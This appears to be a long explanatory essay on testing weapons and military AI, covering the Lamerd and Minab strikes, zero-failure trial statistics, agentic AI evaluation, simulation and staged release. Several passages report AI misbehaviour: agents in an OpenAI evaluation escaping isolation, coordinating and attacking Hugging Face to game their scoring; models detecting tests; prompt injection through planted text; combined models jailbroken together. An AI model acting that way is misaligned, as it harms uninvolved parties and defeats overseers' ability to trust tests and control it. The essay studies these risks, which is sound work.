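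In August the monitoring group Airwars published the first measurements of the damage, according to *New US ‘pinpoint’ missile raises civilian risk concerns after deadly Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel. Its researchers used videos to work out where three missiles had exploded, then measured the distances to the places where people had died. Avina Barzegar, aged two, was playing in her yard 50 metres from one burst when a pellet killed her. A school about 170 metres from the burst over the sports hall was also damaged. A circle with that radius covers about nine hectares. Fifty metres is the greatest distance at which Airwars placed a death, but the pellets may be lethal farther out, since in Lamerd a wall may have stopped them or nobody may have been outside at that range.

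### The American denial

A Pentagon official told Jaafari in late March that the Lamerd strike was under investigation. On 31 March CENTCOM (2026) called the accusations false, saying that US forces had launched no strikes within 30 miles of Lamerd on the first day of the war. It also said that a PrSM is 13 feet long and that the weapon in the footage looked twice that length, like an Iranian Hoveyzeh cruise missile.

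That evening, the munitions expert Trevor Ball estimated the length of the object on film, using the known diameters of the two missiles for scale. Ball (2026) found that the result was much closer to the length of a PrSM than to that of a Hoveyzeh. A Hoveyzeh also has wings and an engine that is visible from some angles. Common Dreams, a left-wing American news site, summarised further evidence that the Times published in April, including a flight path leading back to where US forces were based and the views of three American officials. An analyst told the Times that there was no public evidence of Iranian cruise missiles that burst in the air and scatter tungsten. Israel's military, the other possible attacker, said it had not struck that far south that day.

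These investigations are not fully independent of one another, because the same Janes analyst, Amaël Kotlarski, spoke to both the BBC and the Times. He also acknowledged that experts had no earlier footage of a PrSM in use to compare with the new film. PrSMs still very probably hit Lamerd. CENTCOM has published no launch records to support its denial, and the Iranian weapon it suggested instead matches neither the film nor the damage. In May, CENTCOM's commander told Congress that it was investigating only one case of American fire killing civilians, the one at Minab. CENTCOM repeated its denial about Lamerd in August.

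An Iranian news agency published the names of 21 people killed in the Lamerd strike, and The New York Times confirmed their deaths from photographs of coffins, recordings of funeral speeches and social media. Gujarat Samachar's *US Strike on Lamerd sports hall killed 24, was ‘calculated war crime’* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry put the toll at 24 in May. Some of the injured may have died in the meantime, but outsiders have confirmed only 21 deaths. The Times counted at least five children among the dead and Iranian officials counted seven, perhaps because some of the volleyball players were teenagers.

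### Would more tests have saved anyone in Lamerd?

Nobody has established why the missiles exploded where they did. A lawyer who used to review new weapons for the US Army wrote in Just Security's *“Precision Strike Missiles” (PrSMs) in Iran War* that it was too early to say, and that the Army should withdraw and retest the missile if investigators found a defect.

If the missiles went where their crews aimed them, then someone chose the wrong buildings, or the wrong weapon for a target with homes around it. More test shots would not have corrected a target list that treated the sports hall as part of the base. Walls had separated the two for at least 15 years, and Google Maps showed the hall as a civilian building. The Army's testers probably knew how the pellets would spread, since they had assessed the missile's lethality only months before. It is not publicly known whether the commander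 who ordered the strike had seen their figures.

Testing matters much more if the missiles missed. Early reports put the PrSM's accuracy at under a metre, yet satellite images showed no damage to the compound. Jamming could push a missile off course, and the Army had twice been told to test for that. A manufacturing fault is also possible. Neither explanation is fully satisfying, because one small error does not easily account for missiles bursting over three separate places.

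A rule against firing the PrSM missile into towns would have helped in nearly all of these cases, and the Army could have written it using data it already had. Michael Meier, a former Army adviser on the laws of war, told the Associated Press that it is hard to find a reason to use a PrSM "in a densely populated area".

The missile's first use in combat did not slow sales. The Pentagon has since signed a contract worth more than $4 billion to quadruple production, and Britain and Australia have put more money into the missile. An earlier first use in Iran even reduced scrutiny of the weapon involved. In June 2025 American bombers dropped 14 GBU-57s, the largest bunker-busting bombs, on underground nuclear sites. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*, DOT&E concluded that the bombs had worked as intended and took the weapon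 off its oversight list. That may be reasonable for a bomb with a long test record, but it would be a poor precedent for a new missile whose user denies firing it at the place where people died.

### Minab and the Maven system

A few hours before the Lamerd strike, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab, several hundred miles away, and killed far more people. Many accounts mention the two strikes together, but the Tomahawk has been in service since the 1980s, so the Minab strike was not a new missile's first use. The dispute over Minab is about how the school became a target and whether AI played a part.

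Published death tolls for Minab range from 156 to about 200. Iranian authorities told the BBC that at least 168 people had died, the Times reported 175, and Jaafari gave about 200, which looks like a rounded early estimate. A later count by the Iran Chamber Society (2026), which campaigns on Iran's behalf, found 156 dead, including children, teachers, staff and parents. The figure of about 120 in some reports covers only children and fits the count of 156 fairly well. At most, the evidence supports a total between 156 and 175.

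The school stood very close to a Revolutionary Guards base. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Maven targeting system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Press accounts citing American officials blame the strike on the school on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

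Palantir, which supplies Maven's software, says there is no evidence its product was at fault. The system reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. Maven was in heavy use that day, but it is not yet known whether it proposed the school as a target, or whether a person would have made the same mistake from the same old file.

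More testing of the missile would not have changed what happened in Minab, since by all accounts it hit the building it was sent to, but testing Maven might have. In earlier trials, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. But those trials measured whether it could recognise things in images, and a program could recognise every building in Minab and still pass on a record that listed the school as a barracks. A more useful test would include some out-of-date records among the targets, have ordinary staff work through them at wartime speed, and count how many of those records they caught.

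Such a test would help only if commanders slowed down when the staff missed too many. Wes Bryant, an Air Force veteran who advised a Pentagon centre for protecting civilians, told Jaafari that American forces hit more targets in the first days of this war than in the first six months of the campaign against Islamic State, and that his team could barely keep up even in that earlier campaign. Hegseth had dissolved the centre before the war. Bryant believes that the Minab strike would not have happened if the centre had survived. He is not a neutral judge of his own programme, but the centre existed to support work such as checking whether a building is still a barracks. The reported warnings suggest that someone may have done that check and not been heard.

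## Can an AI weapon be tested well enough before use?

Planting out-of-date records among Maven's targets would show how often its users catch that mistake, but little about mistakes nobody thought to plant. Tests of artillery shells also reveal little about faults nobody thought to test for, but this matters much more for software that learned its behaviour from examples.

How much testing an AI weapon needs depends on its task. An article in Lawfare proposed that testers ask whether they can prove that a specific system does its task lawfully in a specific context, rather than whether an AI can be trustworthy. A drone that may attack only warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea needs far less proof than one that hunts vehicles on village roads.

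### Why a shell is easier to test

Gunners know what affects the flight of a shell, such as the charge, the wind and the temperature of the air. These effects are gradual, so a shell that lands where it should at 10 degrees and at 20 will almost certainly do so at 15. Testers can therefore use a few hundred shots to predict where many thousands of others will land.

Testers have no such assurance with software that learns from examples. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that a vision model can have hundreds of millions of parameters, the internal numbers adjusted in training, which generally have no straightforward meaning. A small change in the model's input can change its answer. The guidebook concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that testers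 struggle to generalise from particular results. It makes an exception for programs that only follow rules written by people, which can be tested like ordinary software.

War makes testing harder because nobody can list in advance every kind of smoke, mud and damage an AI weapon will encounter. A model that learned to recognise tanks from summer footage, for example, may do badly in snow.

The enemy also looks for the conditions in which the model fails. Suppose a drone misses one tank in a hundred on the range, always because of a certain kind of netting. Once the enemy learns this, it will put the netting on every tank, and the drone will miss them all. The 1 per cent miss rate measured on the range was an average over conditions that the testers chose.

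Frequent software updates also make testing harder. If engineers have to change a drone's software about every six weeks, as they do in Ukraine, a team that wants 300 trials of each version has to complete about seven a day. The team may reasonably count some of the old results towards the new version, but only if it knows that the change did not affect the relevant behaviour, which is hard to know with a learned model.

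A test of the software alone leaves out the people who use it. Operators watch a machine less closely as it becomes more reliable, so they are less ready when it fails. A rested crew that knows it is taking part in a test will probably catch more errors than the same crew in its third month at the front.

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found that the Pentagon's core documents for buying software are not very specific about what an AI system must achieve to pass testing when its results vary or its surroundings change. Supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office covers these points in more detail.

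### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose that a drone has attacked the right target in 300 trials out of 300. Its true failure rate, p, could still be above zero, because a drone that fails occasionally may have a lucky run. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Statisticians ask how high p could be before a clean run became less than 5 per cent likely:

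(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This shortcut, called the rule of three, gives the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without deaths, and advised using it for more than 30 patients.

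If a drone completes 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 per cent, or about ten failures in 1,000 engagements. A single failure in those 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent. Lowering the limit from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, or one failure in 1,000 engagements, would take 3,000 trials without a failure.

Small tests prove very little on their own. The US Army fired four shots in the Precision Strike Missile's operational test. By the full equation, which is more accurate than the shortcut for small tests, four shots without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 53 per cent, and a single success rules out only rates above 95 per cent. Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, describes a demonstration in California in which AI agents made by the start-up Scout AI sent out a truck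 and drones, found a target, an unarmed truck, and blew it up with no human intervention along the way. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supports military use of AI but pointed out how hard it is to verify that such models behave reliably. Scout AI expected to need at least another year of development.

Treating the 95 per cent limit as a best guess can lead to bad decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using the limit in further calculations for the sake of caution may have the opposite effect. Suppose an older drone is known to fail 0.6 per cent of the time, and a new drone has completed 300 trials without a failure. The new drone's limit is 1 per cent, which makes it look worse. But someone who began by considering every failure rate equally likely would now expect the new drone to fail about 0.33 per cent of the time, and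 would choose it. Another standard starting assumption, also meant to reflect ignorance, gives about 0.17 per cent. The paper recommends starting from what people already know about similar cases. Gunners have more than a century of records to draw on for a new shell, but the makers of a new kind of AI agent have very few.

All these figures depend on assumptions. O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* states that the trials must be independent and the probability of failure must stay constant. The trials must also resemble the use the tester wants to predict.

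The results of test attacks can easily depend on one another. If a team flies 300 attacks in 30 outings of ten, and the results in each outing depend on that day's light, the ten attacks may all succeed or all fail. The team then has closer to 30 independent trials than 300, and the limit rises to about 10 per cent.

Differences between the trials and the war weaken the evidence even more. Suppose the team flew all 300 attacks in clear air, but a fifth of the real engagements will take place in heavy smoke. The team has no data on smoke, so it cannot rule out that the drone would fail in every one of those engagements. More flights in clear air cannot bring the upper limit on the overall failure rate below 20 per cent, but a few dozen flights in smoke would lower it a great deal.

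### Eight assumptions that agentic AI weakens

A drone that recognises tanks does the same job each time, but an AI agent in a headquarters may take different steps to reach each answer. In August 2026 Richard and colleagues examined how this affects testing. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test in the 240 testing practices they had drawn from 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO. They concluded that agentic AI weakens all eight.

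| What testers assume | How an agent in a headquarters can upset it |
|---|---|
| Actions fall into classes, so one example can stand for many | Two orders both move a unit, but one of them leaves the main attack unprotected |
| Testers know what information the system will receive | The agent chooses its own sources as it works |
| The list of connected tools and databases is fixed | An ally's system joins after approval |
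| Repeated runs come from the same stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small differences grow |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory changes its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The goal stays as the commander set it | The agent reorders priorities, and outsiders cannot tell good judgment from a misread order |
| Parts that work separately will work together | Sound plans for supply and for strikes rest on different timetables |
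| A person can step in when needed | Decisions come too fast, or the operator no longer understands what the agent is doing |

Several of these problems come from the length of the agent's task. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, about 40 per cent of its runs on a 50-step task will contain at least one mistake. Some mistakes won't matter and the agent may correct others, but a tester who looks only at the final answer will not see which ones it left uncorrected. The final answer may also look fine even though the agent did something dangerous along the way.

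Letting the agent choose its sources also gives the enemy a way to manipulate it. Language models don't reliably separate information from instructions, so the agent can treat a sentence planted in a captured document or an intercepted message as an order. Checking that incoming data has the right format does not prevent this.

AI agents can be less safe together than each is alone. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which a malicious user attacked two models that each complied less than 3 per cent of the time, but got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time by using them together. The experiment did not involve a military system, but it is good evidence that testers have to attack the whole team of agents as well as its members.

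Recent AI models also often detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

The study's evidence has limits. It infers its main conclusion from how the agents and the methods work, and most of the research it draws on predates any military use of such agents. Classified programmes may already do better. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts. They also put off assessing the last assumption in the table, that a person can really supervise such a system, because this requires experiments with people. That is a large omission, since governments defend these systems mainly by pointing to the person who approves each decision. Still, the inference is convincing for memory and for sources the agent chooses itself, where the system in use differs by design from the one tested.

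### Narrower claims and expiring evidence

Richard and colleagues think the published testing methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this system is safe for use in command", but could support ten narrower claims as they mature.

- On what the agent may do: it has a defined role and defined limits; testers can recognise an unsafe plan even if the final answer looks acceptable; and software checks the most dangerous actions against written rules before they happen.
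- On whether it stays the same: testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation; they can trace the change to its cause; and a correction reaches every part of the system in time to matter.
- On teams of agents: testers re-establish for the whole team the confidence they had in its members; they can observe what the agents send one another; they can trace a failure to its origin and follow how it spreads; and they can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group.

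The methods for some claims are much more developed than for others. Software that blocks a forbidden action is fairly well understood, provided the prohibition is precise. "Do not send a strike order without an officer's approval" is easy enough to turn into a check, but "follow the commander's intent" is not.

Recognising an unsafe plan is much harder, because somebody has to read through thousands of steps. Developers increasingly give this work to another AI model. In the first comparison of these AI judges with human experts, no judge did well on every kind of task. In another experiment, researchers rewrote only an agent's recorded reasoning and left its actions unchanged, which raised the judges' false positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues would use AI judges to sort through results, but not to certify a system.

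To tell a real change from ordinary variation, testers have to run the same task many times, with the same software and starting memory, and measure how much the results differ. Few developers seem to do this well. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating AI agents, the reported improvement was smaller than the normal difference between runs.

Even good test results can go out of date, because an agent's memory can change its behaviour without any declared change to the system. Richard and colleagues therefore propose that approvals specify the conditions under which they expire and name who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. One way to detect changes in behaviour is to keep a frozen copy of the system as the testers approved it. Staff periodically give the copy a sample of the real inputs and compare its answers with those of the system in use. If the answers differ too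 much, the approval lapses and testing begins again.

Nobody yet knows how far the system can differ from the frozen copy before the gap is too large, and the researchers list this as a main open question. If the limit is too tight, the system will be out of service whenever it learns something useful. Monitors that keep updating their baseline have the opposite fault, because they can miss a slow decline. The frozen copy helps reveal such a decline because it doesn't change.

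### Simulation

Some of the missing evidence could come from simulation, which is cheap to repeat and hurts nobody. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says live tests of every combat scenario are "simply not feasible" and calls for simulation to cover more of them. It also says testers must keep comparing the simulations with results from physical tests.

Simulation tends to fall short in that comparison. During the year, DOT&E rejected one test plan and one master plan for testing, in both cases because the programme had not set aside enough resources to check its simulations. Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two models of enemy threats that the intelligence agencies had validated. According to the report, rivals are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can build accurate models of them.

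A developer can easily run 30,000 simulated attacks. If there are no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below one in 10,000, but only against the simulated enemy. Simulation is much better at finding failures than at showing that there are none. If the drone attacks a simulated ambulance, the developers have learned something they can act on, even if the simulation is crude.

### Exercises

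An exercise lets soldiers use the weapon themselves. African Lion 2026, the largest American-led exercise in Africa, ran from 20 April to 8 May with over 5,600 people from more than 40 nations, according to the U.S. Army's *Historic African Lion 26 concludes* (2026). AFCEA's *African Lion 2026* (2026) reported before the event that the organisers had picked 43 systems to try out but did not expect all of them to arrive. They wanted prototypes that a soldier could already use but that the Army did not yet know enough about to buy. Over three days in the Moroccan desert, soldiers were to defend against drones, attack targets deep behind the enemy's lines, and counterattack with robots that breach obstacles.

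CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) followed the exercise. In one drill, an officer said, staff using Palantir's software took three minutes to reach a targeting decision that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person approved the target. In another drill, a lieutenant estimated, two robots replaced about 40 soldiers in one of the most dangerous jobs in the army, which is a serious argument for such machines. CBS News gave no figure for how often the software proposed the wrong target, so it is hard to judge whether the faster decision was an improvement. The staff may have been faster because the software removed needless delay, or because they had stopped checking.

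African Lion was also poorly suited to revealing some kinds of failure. The organisers liked the site for its open desert, empty airspace and free radio frequencies, conditions in which a drone is least likely to confuse a tank with a tractor or lose its signal. With dozens of systems sharing three days, any one of them was unlikely to get 300 trials. The exercise also involved commercial pressure. According to the U.S. Army's *G-TEAD to test innovative deep attack and counterattack technology*, the buying office that brought eight of the systems looks for products it can deliver within 90 days of an exercise. That leaves little time to repair a fault and test the repair.

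A well-designed exercise has an advantage over both simulation and war. The organisers know where every vehicle is and what it is, so they can count every wrong target. They could add civilian cars, outdated intelligence and an opposing team with a prize for fooling the software, and they could keep the crews awake for the two nights before. Even with these additions, the exercise would cost far less than a missile programme.

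### Silent running

Developers can also run the software on live data without letting it act. Tesla calls this method "shadow mode", and DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon was considering it. In Tesla's cars, new driving software runs in the background while the driver or the old software keeps control. Engineers then compare what the new software would have done with what happened.

Cashman, Milner and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas*, tried something similar on a small scale. Every year National Guard units in New England practise defending critical infrastructure against a simulated cyberattack, in an exercise with more than 300 participants and about 1,500 virtual computers. Alongside the 2025 exercise, the researchers ran a prototype that collects network data for AI analysis. It worked from a copy of the traffic, so it could not disturb anyone.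 The copying kept breaking down, which lost them data but revealed a problem they hadn't expected. Participants also suggested uses the researchers had not thought of, such as keeping records on slow satellite links. The paper does not measure how well the prototype helps to detect attacks, so it is better evidence that silent running can find practical faults than that it can prove accuracy.

Silent running could go much further for a weapon. An army could put target-recognition software on an unarmed reconnaissance drone and have it record everything it would have attacked. If the drone passed 3,000 civilian vehicles and the software marked none as a target, its false-alarm rate would probably be below one in 1,000, provided the vehicles were varied enough to count as independent trials. The test would include the enemy's real camouflage and jamming. Nobody would die from the software's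 mistakes, and this would not be a battlefield trial because the army would not be using the weapon.

Silent running has limits too. Analysts still have to find out what each vehicle really was. Because no attacks happen and operators never see the system's advice, silent running can't show how the enemy would react or whether operators would come to rely on that advice. It also suits a drone better than an agent. A drone can record a target and go on to the next one, but an agent's second step depends on what its first step achieved. Since a silent agent's steps are never carried out, it soon ends up planning for a situation that doesn't exist.

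### Staged release

The weapon's owners eventually have to use it, and they can begin where a failure would do little harm. The drone that recognises tanks might first only suggest targets to a pilot. It might then attack targets the pilot has approved, at first in an area without civilians and only later closer to towns. The owners would need to decide in advance how many uses without a failure each stage requires, and which failures would send the drone back to the previous stage.

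Richard and colleagues borrow a version of this from the makers of self-driving cars, who list the roads, speeds and weather a car is designed for and then test it against that list. They acknowledge that the method will not transfer easily, because a weapon faces an enemy who is trying to defeat it. Even a simple limit such as a boundary on the map depends on satellite navigation, which the enemy often jams first. A drone with such a limit should therefore stop attacking when it can no longer determine its position.

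Staged release in a war is still a battlefield trial, though a far more careful one than most of those in this history. Its success also depends on the judgement of the people who decide when to move to the next stage. Jack Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that testing can no longer be "one and done" and must continue throughout a system's life. This would mean more work for testers, whose numbers the Pentagon has been cutting. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that after large staff cuts in 2025, the remaining DOT&E staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast tracks, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field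 weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

Testing already falls short for some ordinary weapons. DOT&E reported on 26 evaluations in the 2025 financial year and judged the testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Its reasons for the lower ratings included early fielding without any operational test, and testing a different version from the one the troops received. Both problems are likely to be more common with software that changes every few weeks.

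### Can some evidence come only from war?

Richard and colleagues conclude that some evidence can come only from service, but service includes much more than war. An agent that helps a peacetime headquarters track ships is in service, and its memory will grow and its operators will get used to it there too. People who favour early use in combat could quote the conclusion in support, but most of what the researchers want to monitor would show up in such peacetime work.

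Armies discovered many faults in war that they could have found in peacetime, such as the Patriot's clock error. A test in an abandoned town would very probably have shown that the Uran-9 lost contact with its operators among buildings. The American military has such a town for its exercises, with working utilities.

Only war seems to show how a particular enemy will respond once the weapon starts killing its soldiers, and how crews will treat the software after months of fear and exhaustion. Exercises can only approximate these responses, which a commander would be foolish to ignore.

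Some lessons, such as how the enemy responds, can be learned only in combat. They are a reason to keep careful records whenever an army uses a weapon it already has good reason to use, but a much weaker reason to send a weapon to war early. If a drone still fails in rain, its owners will mostly learn about that failure, which they could have found at home without the missing targets and lack of comparisons that make combat results hard to interpret. Knowledge of the enemy's response also goes out of date soonest.

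If Ukraine would be using the weapon anyway, collecting this evidence adds little risk. To get it, a country at peace would have to send its weapon to someone else's war. It could first ask the army fighting there for recordings and run its software on them.

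## What changes when a failure could be very large?

If a drone fails in rain, the army using it loses the drone, misses a target and fixes the fault. Armies have been able to learn this way because most failures were common enough to notice and small enough to survive. They can't learn this way from a weapon that rarely fails but does enormous damage when it does.

Suppose a small attack drone has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong each time an army uses it, and kills 10 bystanders when it does. Suppose also that a huge swarm run by a single program has only a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong, but would then kill 100,000. The expected loss, which is the chance of failure multiplied by the number of deaths, is 1 death for the drone and 100 for the swarm.

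| | Small drone | Huge swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure per use | 10% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it fails | 10 | 100,000 |
| Expected deaths per use | 1 | 100 |
| Chance of 30 uses without a failure | 4% | 97% |

The swarm is a hundred times more reliable than the drone, but its expected loss is a hundred times higher. It would also look much safer in a battlefield trial. After 30 uses, the drone would probably have failed about three times, enough to alert its owners to a problem, while the swarm would probably not have failed at all. But by the rule of three, 30 uses without a failure show only that the swarm's failure rate is likely to be below 10 per cent, and a rate near that limit would mean about 10,000 expected deaths per use.

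More trials don't help much. A swarm that fails 0.1 per cent of the time has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in the 3,000 uses needed to show that its failure rate is that low. The army would then learn the failure rate from the disaster it wanted to avoid. Repairing a fault that killed ten people may save more than ten later, but it is hard to imagine a repair that would justify 100,000 deaths, since the army could have prevented them by not using the swarm.

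Expected loss alone doesn't settle whether to use such a weapon. A state facing an invasion that would kill a million people might reasonably accept an expected loss of 100 lives. But it would need good evidence beforehand that the risk was that low, because evidence from using the swarm would come too late.

### How a fault grows

Large drone swarms, cyber agents that attack computer networks, software that helps command major forces, and AI that informs nuclear decisions could all plausibly do damage on a very large scale, though in different ways.

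The main danger with a swarm is that many copies can fail in the same way at once. Suppose that each of 1,000 drones attacks the wrong target 1 per cent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, about ten drones attack the wrong target on each mission, and hardly ever more than 25. But the drones all run the same software, and it may have a fault that appears only in a certain kind of light, which occurs on one mission in a hundred. All 1,000 drones then attack the wrong targets on that mission, and none do on the other 99. The average is still ten mistakes per mission, but the worst mission is far worse. An enemy who discovers the fault may also be able to choose when the drones fail.

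With command software, speed matters more, because the harm from a fault depends on how much the system does before someone stops it. On the first day in Iran, the pace was about 1,000 targets in 24 hours. At that pace, a fault that got one target in twenty wrong would cause about 12 wrong strikes if the staff took six hours to notice. At ten times the pace, it would cause about 125, and the staff would have to notice ten times faster to keep the number at 12.

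### NotPetya

A cyber weapon can also spread to people who have nothing to do with the war, even without AI. On 27 June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that made computers useless by encrypting their data. Its purpose was to paralyse Ukrainian banks, firms and government offices, though it looked like the work of criminals demanding a ransom. The attackers spread it through software that Ukraine required companies to use for tax reporting.

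Some of those companies belonged to multinationals. Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes how NotPetya brought the shipping company Maersk to a halt, caused chaos at ports around the world, and left the drug maker Merck unable to supply vaccines to an American health agency. It gives an estimate of $10 billion for the total damage. Maersk alone lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate".

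Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023), in *Pirates without borders*, found that the losses spread along supply chains from the directly hit companies to their customers, which amplified the initial drop in profits four-fold. The customers maintained investment and employment, largely by borrowing from banks. The three economists' earlier article pointed out that NotPetya had not hit those banks, and that the outcome could have been much worse if it had.

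NotPetya did to each computer roughly what its makers intended, but they misjudged or ignored how closely Ukrainian computers were connected to those elsewhere. A trial on a closed network would have confirmed that the program worked, but would not have shown that it would spread to companies such as Maersk. The reach of an AI agent that chose its own route through networks would be even harder to predict.

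### An evaluation that escaped

A trial on a closed network is also safe only if the network stays closed. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the independent evaluator METR. Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scoring worked, so that they could pass anyway.

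More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already using the shared message board quickly joined the attack, although they wrote in their recorded reasoning that it was outside their task. The agents ran on more than one model, and they gave one another assignments and help. Agents can therefore fail together because they communicate, as well as because they run the same software.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. Their counts may be somewhat off, but the evaluation almost certainly harmed a company that had no part in it. H in the earlier inequality has to include people harmed by a test as well as those harmed by a weapon in use.

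### When the other side reacts

Even a small failure can escalate if an adversary mistakes it for an attack. Suppose a software fault sends a swarm of drones across a border. The government on the other side doesn't know about the fault and has to decide quickly whether the crossing was deliberate.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated 21 nuclear crises between AI models playing the leaders of rival powers. Each turn, both sides chose a move at the same time, with options from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a move with a more aggressive one. Only the player whose move was replaced knew this was an accident, so its opponent could not be sure whether an escalation was deliberate.

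Nuclear threats rarely worked, with opponents de-escalating after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level moves. Time pressure also seemed to affect escalation. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, but in games with one it went much further, once to a final nuclear warning and once to an expanded nuclear campaign. It never chose all-out nuclear war, but accidents turned both of those choices into it. In the second case, the model had just described its strikes as strictly limited to military targets.

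These results are weak evidence about real crises. The models are no longer the best available, and the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Every game also ended with a winner, which may have favoured aggression. The accidents were part of the rules, so they don't measure how often real systems fail, but they illustrate that carefully limiting a decision does little good if the system carrying it out exceeds those limits.

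Real warning systems have failed too. RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian-language summary of an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, says that on 5 October 1960 a new American radar system in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. The radar had picked up the moon rising over Norway. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning of five American missiles and did not report it to his superiors, because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve many more. In both cases, someone had a little time to doubt the warning. Orlando warns that newer missiles could cut the time for a decision to as little as three minutes, which has led some experts to favour automatic retaliation.

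AI might also be used before any missile is launched. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that AI is entering the systems that try to predict a nuclear launch and prevent it by striking first. A false prediction would be very hard to catch, since radar could not show whether a launch was coming.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller, one of the physicists working on the American atomic bomb, noticed that the explosion would be hotter than anything ever seen on Earth. It might cause nuclei in the air or the sea to fuse, and the heat from that fusion might set off neighbouring nuclei until the reaction had spread around the world. The physicists could not use trial and error to find out whether this would happen, because one failure would have left nobody to learn from it.

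Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group that included Teller, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes Compton's recollection that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk. The physicists immediately did more calculations.

A reaction can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. The energy would come mainly from nitrogen nuclei fusing, and it would be lost mainly as hot electrons radiated it away. The physicists could estimate both. In a version of the calculation written up in 1946, they exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, and the losses still exceeded the gains. Teller had been convinced long before then that the air would not ignite. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with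 a Nuclear Weapon*, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets at the Trinity test in July 1945 on whether it would end all life, but physicists already knew that it could not.

The Manhattan Project answered its largest safety question before it tested anything, but Ord criticizes how it did so, because wartime secrecy ruled out outside review and the physicists had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer. He suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem separately, and that another group could have been assigned to argue against the bomb.

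The same laboratory later made a serious mistake in a somewhat similar calculation. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, its scientists assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would not contribute to the explosion. It did, and the bomb was three times as powerful as they had predicted. Ord cites this as a reason to doubt that the chance of a major error in 1942 was below 1 per cent. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the Bravo scientists were trying to predict the size of an explosion, whereas the earlier group could leave a margin for error. However, such a margin would not protect against factors the group had not thought to include.

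Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a general point about very small risks. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose that engineers put the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is one chance in a thousand that their argument contains a serious flaw. If it does, suppose the chance of disaster is really one in ten. The total risk is then about

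0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0001

or one in 10,000, a hundred times the engineers' figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that they are wrong. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total, but having somebody else check it might.

Developers of military AI have a harder task than the physicists did. The physicists could rely on the known laws that nitrogen obeys, but nobody has a theory that predicts when a learned model will fail, and a swarm's software may be updated every six weeks. No one can yet do a comparable calculation for that software. The example is a good argument for settling the largest questions before a trial, but it doesn't show how to do so.

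It also leaves the problem of rivals unsolved. If Teller's first fear had been right, a secret German bomb could have ignited the atmosphere just as an American one could. Ord notes that when several parties can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. If nine armies judge a swarm too dangerous to use and a tenth disagrees, the tenth will still use it.

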